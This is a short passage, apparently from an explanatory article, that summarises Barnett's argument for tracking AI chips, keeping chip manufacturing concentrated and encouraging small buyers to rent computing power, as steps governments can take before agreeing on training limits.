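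The developments also make one another worse. Better algorithms are more dangerous when there are many untracked chips to run them on. If states refuse inspections, none of them can check whether the others are obeying research restrictions, and the restrictions may collapse. Barnett thinks states that deeply distrust each other could still accept inspections, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear sites.

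Governments would have no clear sign that they had waited too long. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends measures that governments can take before they agree on any limit. They could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places. They could also restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead.

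Small companies and universities would lose some independence under these rules, but the rules would cost far less than a ban on training.
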